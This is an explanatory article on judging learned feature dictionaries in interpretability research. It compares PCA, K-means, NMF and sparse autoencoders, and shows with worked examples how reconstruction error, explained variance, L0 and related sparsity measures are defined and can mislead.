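# Reconstruction error and sparsity as criteria for judging learned feature dictionaries

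## What a feature dictionary is and why it is judged by two numbers

A feature dictionary is a set of directions that researchers extract from a neural network's internal activity, hoping that each direction stands for one concept the network represents, such as Arabic script or a car wheel. Feature dictionaries are a main tool of interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute and how. Researchers usually compare dictionaries by two numbers. Reconstruction error measures how much the network's activity differs from a copy rebuilt from the dictionary's directions. Sparsity measures how few directions the copy uses for each input. Neither number directly measures whether a direction stands for a concept.

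### From one activation to a factorisation

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails in language models. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

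They therefore rewrote each activation $x$ as a weighted sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

The directions $d_i$ are the atoms of the dictionary. They and the offset $b$ are the same for every input. The coefficients $f_i$ make up the code, which varies with the input and gives the amount of each atom in the activation. A feature is a property that the network represents, whereas an atom is a learned direction that may or may not match a feature.

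One of their atoms seems to match Arabic script well. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this atom has a non-zero coefficient. Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed it, because the neuron whose activity follows the atom most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages.

For many inputs at once the same sum becomes a product of matrices. Stack $n$ activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, put the $k$ atoms in the columns of $V$, and put the codes in the rows of $U$. The task is then to find $U$ and $V$ such that

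$$A \approx UV^\top,$$

where "≈" means that the sum of the squared differences between the two sides is as small as the method can make it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that a whole family of techniques solves this one problem and that the members differ in the conditions they place on $U$ and $V$. Four of them come up again and again.

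K-means sorts the activations into $k$ groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group, the centroid. The centroids are the atoms, and each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The rebuilt activations stay close to ones the network produces. But a photograph of a dog on grass gets only one atom, although we would like separate atoms for the dog and the grass.

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the orthogonal directions ($V^\top V = I$) along which the activations vary most. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other dictionary with the same number of atoms reaches a lower squared error. However, the codes are dense, with practically every coefficient non-zero, and the atoms partly cancel one another because coefficients can be negative. PCA can also miss features that never vary. Fel and colleagues point out that if every picture in a collection shows a dog's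 head, the head adds no variance and PCA may give it no atom.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix ($U \ge 0$, $V \ge 0$). Because atoms can then only add to each other, they tend to look like parts of things, and the codes tend to have a fair number of zeros. The activations must also be non-negative. Many image classifiers meet this requirement because their layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

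A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a bias and, in the basic version, applies a ReLU to produce the code. The decoder multiplies the code by the atoms to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both parts to lower the error while a penalty or a cap holds most coefficients at zero. After training, the encoder turns a new activation into a code in one pass, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem each time. This speed matters at the scale used by Bricken and colleagues, who trained on 8 billion activations. They also chose SAEs because classical dictionary-learning algorithms are so powerful that they might extract features the network being studied cannot itself access, whereas an SAE's encoder closely resembles one of that network's own layers.

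### Features as directions, and superposition

Rebuilding activations as sums of atoms makes sense only if the network represents features as directions and adds those directions together when several features are present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) brought this assumption into wide use under the name "linear representation hypothesis". The best-known support for it comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

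*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version looks false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a single atom can't represent a circle, so a dictionary has to use several atoms for the day of the week. The weak version is very hard to refute, partly because the result of a test depends heavily on which feature one looks for. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when identifying stones as black or white, but 99% when identifying them as "my stone" or "your stone". The survey documents that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify tools such as SAEs, without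 testing it.

A layer of 512 neurons can represent more than 512 features if their directions overlap a little. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it in tiny networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

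*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why rarity matters with a worked example. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, so that the inner product of any two is −1/2. Suppose that only the first feature is present, with strength $t$. Measuring the activation along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which recovers the values of all three features exactly, even though the activation has only two dimensions. Now suppose all three features are present with equal strength. Their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one that contains none of the features. Superposition works to the extent that inputs like this are rare.

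The dictionary should therefore hold more atoms than the activation has dimensions, perhaps many more, and the codes should be mostly zeros. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 atoms for a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

### Why low error, and why few atoms

Low error matters because an explanation in terms of atoms leaves out whatever part of an activation the dictionary fails to rebuild. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, raised this objection to an earlier method that grouped pieces of images and discarded those that fitted no group. Users of that method could not tell how much information had been discarded. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) argued in *CRAFT* that minimising the error should ensure that the atoms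 are mostly concepts relevant to the network, since irrelevant ones would not help to rebuild its activations.

Low error alone is easy to achieve, though. If the atoms are the individual neurons and each activation is its own code, the error is exactly zero, but the dictionary still includes the neuron that responds to citations, web requests and Korean.

Sparsity rules this out, or at least penalizes it, and there are two arguments for sparsity. The first is that sparse codes are easier for a person to understand. A sum of 4,096 concepts, all present in different amounts, explains an input about as well as the raw activation does, but a person can read through a sum of twenty. Fel and colleagues value sparse codes because they select a minimal set of useful concepts for each image.

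The other argument is mathematical, and it matters more for whether atoms match features. Many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, and sparsity gives a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose a network has two features, along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and produces the activations (2, 0) and (0, 3), each containing one feature. A dictionary with those two directions as atoms has zero error and needs one coefficient per activation. A dictionary with the atoms (1, 1) and (1, −1) also has zero error, because (2, 0) is the sum of the two atoms and (0, 3) is 1.5 times their difference, but it needs two coefficients per activation. Counting coefficients therefore identifies the dictionary whose atoms match the features, which measuring error alone could not do.

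The ambiguity is worse when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, because each activation then generally has infinitely many exact codes even after the dictionary is fixed. Only the sparsity requirement narrows them down. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) based their method on this reasoning in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assumed that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown true features, and cited earlier theory and experiments in which minimising the error plus a sparsity penalty recovered the directions that had generated the data.

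The argument assumes that the true features are themselves sparse. If both features in the two-dimensional example had been present in equal strength in most inputs, the activations would have clustered along (1, 1), and counting coefficients would have favoured the wrong dictionary. Bricken and colleagues thought sparse features were likely, based on the examples then known in language models, but said they had a limited understanding of what features exist.

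Neither low error nor sparsity is enough on its own to judge a dictionary. A code of all zeros is as sparse as possible but reconstructs nothing. Researchers report both numbers because a trivial solution that does well on one does badly on the other.

### Where the pair comes from

Neuroscientists used both criteria long before anyone applied them to artificial networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to know why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They conjectured that any natural image consists of a few elements from a large set, and minimised the squared error of the rebuilt image plus a penalty that grows as activity spreads over more coefficients. They trained 192 atoms on small patches from ten landscape photographs. The atoms became localised, oriented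 edges much like those the cells prefer, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the images' variance. PCA on the same kind of data gives patterns that mostly don't resemble those any known cell prefers. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examined codes with more atoms than the input has effective dimensions, which is also the case for today's SAEs.

Interpretability researchers reached the same point while trying to find which visual concepts an image classifier relies on, without having to name and label the concepts beforehand. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) cut images of one class into segments and ran K-means on the segments' activations. Using this method, ACE, they found that a well-known classifier recognised basketball pictures more by the players' jerseys than by the ball. Zhang and colleagues'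 method, ICE, replaced the clustering with matrix factorisation so that they could turn concepts back into activations and measure how much was lost. They also warned that faithfulness to the network and interpretability to people can conflict. CRAFT applied non-negative matrix factorisation to random crops of images.

Fel and colleagues recognised all of these as dictionary learning in 2023, so they could borrow that field's measures, including relative reconstruction error and sparsity. The two SAE papers on language models appeared the same year, and the wide dictionary with sparse codes became the standard form. By the time *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) appeared, researchers routinely compared methods by squared error against the number of non-zero coefficients.

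### Stand-ins for an unknown answer

Olshausen and Field could check their results against evidence outside the cost function. They first ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known components, and it recovered those components. For natural images, they could compare the results with decades of recordings from real cells. A researcher with a dictionary for a language model has no such reference, because nobody has a list of the network's features to compare with the atoms.

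Researchers have not even settled what would belong on the list. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote that a concept is not easy to define precisely, and listed desirable properties instead. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and tentatively favoured any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. On the second view, there may be no single correct dictionary to recover. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which two models of how concepts produce activations predict exactly the same activations but differ in which concept produces a given one.

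So error and sparsity serve as substitutes that a computer can calculate from $A$, $U$ and $V$ without labels or human judges. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as proxies that researchers use because true features are rarely available. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a better single measure. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together, but gave it up because it did not generally match how interpretable the atoms seemed to them. They instead combined inspecting atoms by hand, counting how often atoms fire, checking the error, and testing on toy models with known answers.

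*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spells out why reconstruction error and sparsity are taken as evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. The argument is that if a dictionary may use only a few atoms per input, atoms that point in the wrong directions should ruin the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction must mean that the atoms are right. This is plausible, but no one can check it directly on a real network. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that a dictionary's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models, where the experimenter has chosen the features.

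## How reconstruction error and sparsity are computed

Reconstruction error and sparsity each come in several forms, and papers often use one name for different forms. A small example is enough to tell them apart. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network produces four activations:

$$(2, 0),\quad (3, 0),\quad (1.2, 1.6),\quad (1.8, 2.4)$$

The true features are the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Each activation is one of them multiplied by 2 or 3. The true dictionary has these two directions as its atoms, so it reconstructs every activation exactly, with the codes (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 3).

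PCA and K-means find different dictionaries. Uncentred PCA, which skips the usual subtraction of the average activation, gives the atoms (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.894). Neither is a true feature, but together they also rebuild every activation exactly. For instance, the code for (2, 0) is (1.789, 0.894). PCA with a single component keeps only the atom (0.894, 0.447). K-means with two groups puts (2, 0) with (3, 0) and (1.2, 1.6) with (1.8, 2.4), so its centroids are (2.5, 0) and (1.5, 2).

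### Relative error

The simplest measure of error is the mean squared error (MSE), the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over activations. K-means misses each of the four activations by a distance of 0.5, so its MSE is 0.25. How good that is depends on the size of the activations. Later layers of a language model tend to produce larger activations, so MSE varies a lot between layers and between models, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out.

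Relative reconstruction error removes the scale:

$$E = \frac{\lVert A - UV^\top \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the dictionary has an offset, the reconstruction includes it. Many papers report $E^2$, the total squared error divided by the total squared length of the activations.

In the example, the squared lengths are 4, 9, 4 and 9, which sum to 26. The true dictionary and two-component PCA both have an error of 0. One-component PCA has a total squared error of 5.2, so $E^2$ is 0.20 and $E$ is 0.447. K-means has a total squared error of 1, so $E^2$ is 0.038 and $E$ is 0.196.

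Converting between $E$ and $E^2$ is easy if the reader knows which one a paper reports. Fel and colleagues compare dictionaries by "relative ℓ2" but give no formula for it in the main text or appendices. The name suggests the unsquared form, because an ℓ2 norm is a square root. A value of 0.6 would then mean a squared error of 36% of the squared length, or 60% if they report the squared form.

Another option is to compute the ratio for each activation separately and then average the ratios. The documentation of a software library, the Kempner Institute's *Metrics for Dictionary Learning*, describes its relative error this way. For K-means the result is 0.208 instead of 0.196, because an error of 0.5 raises the average more on an activation of length 2 than on one of length 3. The difference can be much larger on real data if some activations are close to zero. The library adds a tiny constant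 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Some papers also report cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of an activation and its reconstruction. K-means scores 1, the maximum, on the example because each centroid points in the same direction as the activations in its group and only the lengths are wrong.

### Explained variance

Relative error compares a dictionary with one that outputs zero for every input, which has $E^2 = 1$. Most SAE papers use a stricter baseline, which always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$. Explained variance is

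$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction of activation $x_i$. The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, call it normalised MSE, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms. The same baseline appears in recent work such as He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents a large set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 language models.

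An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than predicting the mean, and an FVU above 1 means it does worse. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes that FVU can exceed 1, in which case explained variance is negative.

To convert from relative error, split the total squared length into a part due to the mean and a part due to variation around it:

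$$\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2 = n\lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

Let $m$ be the share of the total that belongs to the mean, $n\lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2 / \lVert A \rVert^2$. The denominator of explained variance is then $(1-m)\lVert A \rVert^2$, so

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{E^2}{1-m}.$$

If the mean carries 90% of the squared norm, a dictionary that always predicts the mean has a relative squared error of only 0.10 but an explained variance of 0. A dictionary with a relative squared error of 0.05 explains half the variance. Explained variance equals $1 - E^2$ only when the mean is zero, so converting $E$ to explained variance requires knowing $m$.

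In the example, the mean is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5. It accounts for 4 × 5 = 20 of the total squared length of 26, which leaves 6 for the variance. K-means explains 1 − 1/6 = 0.833 of the variance. One-component PCA explains only 1 − 5.2/6 = 0.133 of the variance, although it accounts for 80% of the squared length. Its single atom points in the same direction as the mean, so it mostly reproduces the mean.

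Giving the dictionary an offset also affects the reconstruction error. Subtracting the mean before running PCA and adding it back afterwards reduces the squared error with one component from 5.2 to 0.8. The explained variance is then 0.867, slightly better than with K-means. The offset works like an additional atom that is always on, but counts of active atoms leave it out.

### Where the conversion fails

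The formula assumes that both papers add up the errors before dividing. Some evaluation code instead computes explained variance separately for each activation and averages the results, which gives more weight to activations near the mean. In the example, this lowers the K-means score from 0.83 to 0.81 and raises the one-component PCA score from 0.13 to 0.15. Since the scores move in opposite directions, no fixed factor converts one version into the other.

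Definitions based on the variance of the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, have a different problem: they leave out any error that is the same for every activation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both define explained variance this way. Suppose a faulty dictionary adds (1, 1) to each of the true dictionary's reconstructions. The total squared error is 8, more than the 6 from predicting the mean, so explained variance as defined above is −0.33. But the residual is the same for every activation, so its variance is zero and the residual-based version gives a perfect 1. This probably matters little for a well-trained SAE, because training the offset should keep the average residual close to zero, and the two versions then agree.

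Preprocessing can matter more. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's entries from that activation and scale the result to length 1 before computing the error. Their error therefore reflects the directions of the activations but not their lengths. Scaling alone would turn the example's four activations into two pairs of identical ones, which K-means would reconstruct perfectly.

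Explained variance can be misleading, even when computed correctly, if one direction dominates. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove them, because most tokens don't have them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. Their SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

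The arithmetic resembles the conversion above. If a direction carries a share $w$ of the variance and the error along it is negligible, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor $1/(1-w)$ is about 890. Delisle and Tan found that the approximation matched direct measurements to within 0.2%. So an explained variance of 99.9% could be excellent or mediocre, depending on $w$.

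The choice of tokens can change $w$ drastically. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs trained on language models, leaves out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. Two evaluations of the same dictionary can therefore give very different results if only one excludes such tokens.

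### Fraction of zeros and L0

Sparsity measures usually start from a count. Let $k$ be the width of the dictionary and $n$ the number of activations, so that the codes contain $nk$ coefficients in total. The fraction of zeros, $Z$, is the share of these coefficients that are exactly zero. L0 is the average number of non-zero coefficients per activation. Each follows from the other if the width is known:

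$$L_0 = k\,(1 - Z), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{L_0}{k}$$

All the measures so far, applied to the example, give:

| Dictionary | Relative squared error | Relative error | Explained variance | Fraction of zeros | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PCA, two components | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PCA, one component | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.133 | 0 | 1 |
| K-means, two centroids | 0.038 | 0.196 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 1 |
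| Mean only | 0.231 | 0.480 | 0 | – | 0 |

The error is zero for both the true dictionary and two-component PCA under any normalisation, so only sparsity distinguishes them. K-means is as sparse as the true dictionary, but its error is greater than zero.

The same thing happens at full scale with the PCA baseline in *SAEBench*, which is fitted on 200 million activations and keeps every component. It reconstructs the activations perfectly, and its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions in an activation.

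The fraction of zeros is convenient for small dictionaries but changes little with L0 in large ones. With a width of 20, a value of 0.95 means one active atom per activation, 0.90 means two, and 0.50 means ten. With a width of 65,536, an L0 of 50 gives 0.9992 and an L0 of 500 gives 0.9924, so a tenfold difference in how many atoms a person has to read changes the fraction by less than 0.01. He et al. trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms with L0 targets of 80 and 160, and all four combinations have between 99% and 99.9% zeros.

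A code with a high fraction of zeros can also have many active atoms. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the share of active atoms in dictionaries of width 4,096. For a standard SAE on Google's Gemma 2, the share is 0.072, so almost 93% of the coefficients are zero, but about 295 atoms are still active per activation. For a standard SAE on GPT-2, the share is 0.352, or about 1,442 atoms.

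Readers also have to check whether a sparsity score counts zero or non-zero coefficients. Fel and colleagues define sparsity in their text as the share of *non-zero* coefficients, $\lVert u \rVert_0 / k$, but their table reports the share of zeros, with 0.95 for K-means and 0 for PCA. For K-means the share of zeros is always $1 - 1/k$, so 0.95 implies 20 atoms, a number they don't state. The name L0 normally refers to the number of non-zero coefficients, but the Kempner Institute documentation describes its `l0` function as the average number of *zero* elements.

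L0 is an average, so it may hide large differences between inputs. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest coefficients of each code and sets the rest to zero (here $k$ is the chosen number of active atoms, not the width), so every input uses the same number of atoms. In a JumpReLU SAE, the type that He and colleagues trained, each atom has its own threshold and the number of active atoms varies between inputs. An L0 of 80 could then come from some inputs that use 20 atoms and others that use 300. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles alongside the mean, which shows such a spread.

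### Small values and dead atoms

Counting exact zeros treats a coefficient of 0.0001 the same as a coefficient of 10. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) considered this unsuitable for most practical purposes and completely inappropriate for noisy data. If noise changes the first activation in the example from (2, 0) to (2, 0.01), an exact reconstruction from the true atoms needs coefficients of 1.9925 and 0.0125. The number of active atoms doubles, although the activation has barely changed.

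SAEs mostly avoid this problem because a ReLU, a threshold or a TopK rule sets small coefficients to exactly zero. PCA has no such step and produces exact zeros only by coincidence. A difference in their exact-zero counts therefore partly reflects how each method computes its codes.

One remedy is to count only coefficients above a threshold $\epsilon$. A threshold of 0.05 would ignore the 0.0125 in the example and restore the count of one. However, the result depends on the choice of $\epsilon$, which Hurley and Rickard saw as a drawback. It also depends on the length of the atoms. Making the true atoms 100 times longer shrinks the codes to 0.02 and 0.03 without changing the reconstructions. All coefficients then fall below the threshold, so the measured L0 is zero. A thresholded count is meaningful only if the atoms have a fixed length, usually 1.

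Another problem is dead atoms, which never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of an SAE's atoms can end up dead if nothing in training prevents it, and they cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million atoms in which only 12 million were alive. With their countermeasures, 7% of the atoms in a 16-million-atom dictionary were dead.

Dead atoms do not affect the reconstruction or L0, but they raise the fraction of zeros. Adding two dead atoms to the true dictionary in the example leaves its error at 0 and its L0 at 1, but raises its fraction of zeros from 0.5 to 0.75. A dictionary can therefore look sparser just because it has more dead atoms, which is another reason to prefer L0 for wide dictionaries and to report the number of dead atoms with it.

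The number of dead atoms depends on how many tokens are checked. Gao and colleagues call an atom dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, while *Sparse Feature Circuits* counts an atom as alive if it fires at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. An atom that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 100 times in 10 million tokens but has only a 0.5% chance of firing in a batch of 512. The shorter test would almost always miss such rare atoms, which may be the ones that represent specific concepts.

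### Why the ℓ1 norm is a poor report of sparsity

Papers sometimes report the ℓ1 norm of the codes, which is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The basic SAE is trained to minimise the squared error plus a multiple of this norm, because the norm has a useful gradient. The number of non-zero coefficients doesn't have one, since it stays the same when a non-zero coefficient changes slightly.

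As a measure of sparsity, the ℓ1 norm conflates the number of active coefficients with their size. In the example, its average is 2.5 for the true dictionary, 3.35 for two-component PCA, 2.24 for one-component PCA and 1 for K-means. By this measure, K-means and one-component PCA are sparser than the true dictionary, although all three use exactly one atom per activation.

K-means has a low ℓ1 norm because its atoms are long, and one-component PCA has one because its reconstructions are too short. Scaling the k-means atoms to length 1 raises the ℓ1 norm to 2.5, the same as for the true dictionary. Making every atom ten times longer divides the ℓ1 norm by ten and changes nothing else, which is why SAE training often holds the atoms at a fixed length. Hurley and Rickard required that a measure of sparsity stay the same when all coefficients grow by the same factor, a requirement that L0 meets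 but the ℓ1 norm doesn't.

Gao and colleagues point out that the ℓ1 penalty pushes all positive coefficients towards zero, including those that ought to be large. A lower ℓ1 norm may therefore mean that the SAE has shrunk its coefficients and lost some reconstruction quality without reducing the number of active atoms.

Some measures take the sizes of coefficients into account without depending on their overall scale. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met all six. It is high when a few coefficients make up most of the total. In the example it is 0.5 for each code of the true dictionary and 0.17 for each code of two-component PCA, so it ranks the two correctly without relying on exact zeros. But under one of the six criteria, adding zeros to a code must increase its measured sparsity.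 Adding two dead atoms to the true dictionary therefore raises its Gini index from 0.5 to 0.75, the same increase as in its fraction of zeros, while L0 stays at 1.

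## What the two criteria showed for PCA, K-means and NMF on image classifiers

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF in their 2023 paper on concept extraction. They took activations from three image classifiers (EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) at the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The images came from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used each method to build a separate dictionary for each class from 16,000 images, and averaged the scores over the ten classes. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so the 16,000 images are probably crops.

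The table gives each score in the order EfficientNetV2 / ResNet50 / MobileNetV2.

| Method | Relative error | Fraction of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| NMF | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| K-means | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 |

None of the dictionaries reconstructs the activations very accurately. PCA has the lowest error, 0.54, which means it misses 29% of their squared length if the reported errors are unsquared.

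PCA has the lowest reconstruction error on all three networks, followed by NMF and then K-means. This ranking was predictable without running the experiment.

### Why PCA comes first

A dictionary with $k$ atoms and no offset produces reconstructions $UV^\top$ of rank at most $k$, which means that they all lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the lowest error that any such matrix can reach. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the activations as

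$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i \, p_i q_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

The $q_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space, the $p_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 with one entry per input, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much of the data lies along each direction. Let $A_k$ be the sum of the first $k$ terms. The theorem states that every matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$ satisfies

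$$\lVert A - B \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert A - A_k \rVert^2 = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2.$$

To prove this, suppose the rows of $B$ lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace $S$. The point of $S$ closest to an activation is the activation's perpendicular projection, so the best $B$ projects every activation onto $S$. By Pythagoras, the squared error is then $\lVert A \rVert^2$ minus the total squared length of the projections. That total is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i$, where $c_i$ is the squared length of the projection of $q_i$ onto $S$. Each $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the $c_i$ sum to $k$ over a full set of perpendicular directions. The total is therefore largest when $c_i$ is 1 for the $k$ largest singular values and 0 for the rest. This happens when $S$ contains $q_1, \dots, q_k$, and projecting onto that subspace gives $A_k$.

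Uncentred PCA uses $q_1, \dots, q_k$ as its atoms, so it reaches the minimum. The four activations in the previous section's example have squared singular values of 20.8 and 5.2, so no dictionary with one atom and no offset can have a squared error below 5.2, which is what one-component PCA achieved. Subtracting the mean first gives PCA an offset in addition to its $k$ atoms, so its error is the same or lower.

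### Why K-means comes last

K-means has to choose from a smaller set of dictionaries than NMF. If the activations are non-negative, the centroids are too, because they are averages of activations. The codes contain only zeros and ones. Every K-means solution therefore meets NMF's conditions, and the best NMF solution must be at least as good as the best K-means solution. NMF's reconstructions in turn have rank at most $k$, so the Eckart–Young bound applies to them. For the best solution of each kind,

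$$E_{\text{PCA}} \le E_{\text{NMF}} \le E_{\text{K-means}}.$$

With two atoms, the squared errors in the example are 0, 0 and 1.

The argument depends on K-means minimising the same error as PCA and NMF. Bauckhage (2015) proved this in detail in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization*. The same relationship appears in work on fast clustering algorithms. *Dimensionality Reduction for k-Means Clustering and Low Rank Approximation* (2014) treats K-means as low-rank approximation with an extra constraint, and *Scalable Kernel K-Means Clustering with Nystrom Approximation* (2017) describes PCA as a relaxation of the K-means problem.

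PCA has an exact solution that is easy to compute, but algorithms for NMF and K-means may not find the best solution. NMF is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The usual approach, as Fel and colleagues explain in the CRAFT paper, is to hold one of the two matrices fixed, solve for the other, and alternate until the error stops falling. This can end in a local minimum, as can standard K-means algorithms, so a poor run of NMF could have a higher error than a good run of K-means. But neither can have a lower error than PCA with the same number of atoms.

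### What the scores add to the constraints

Most of the sparsity scores follow from the constraints as well: K-means with 20 atoms always scores 0.95, and PCA practically always scores 0.

Of the three methods, only NMF has a sparsity that depends on the activations. It has no sparsity penalty, but its coefficients cannot be negative, so a coefficient stays at zero where a negative value would have lowered the error. With 20 atoms, the reported sparsity corresponds to about 6 active atoms per image on EfficientNetV2, 11 on ResNet50 and 7 on MobileNetV2.

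NMF's error is only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, whereas K-means's is 0.11 to 0.12 higher. On these layers, limiting each image to a single atom therefore raises the error about four times as much as forbidding negative numbers does, or more. This suggests that images of one class differ by mixing several properties rather than falling into 20 tight groups.

However, the ranking gives no evidence about whether the atoms are concepts. The best solutions would rank in the same order for a table of random non-negative numbers, or for a classifier with random weights and non-negative activations. People can easily see the difference between the atoms of a random classifier and those of a trained one. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, the atoms for the class "chain saw" mostly responded to colours, whereas the trained network gave atoms for things like the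 engine and the saw blade.

### Three more measures

Fel and colleagues did not rely on error and sparsity alone. They added three measures, and lower is better for all of them in this table:

| Measure | PCA | NMF | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
| Distance between distributions ("FID") | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 |
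| Distance from real activations ("OOD") | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

Stability measures whether a method finds the same atoms in different samples of the data. Fel and colleagues ran each method on several subsets of 1,000 images, paired the atoms from different runs to get the best overall match, and measured the cosine similarity within each pair. K-means ranks first on this measure and PCA last, the reverse of their earlier places.

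PCA does badly because, when two singular values are almost equal, it can rotate the two corresponding atoms within their plane with almost no effect on the error. A slightly different sample can therefore produce quite different atoms. The subspace may still be stable, but people try to interpret the individual atoms.

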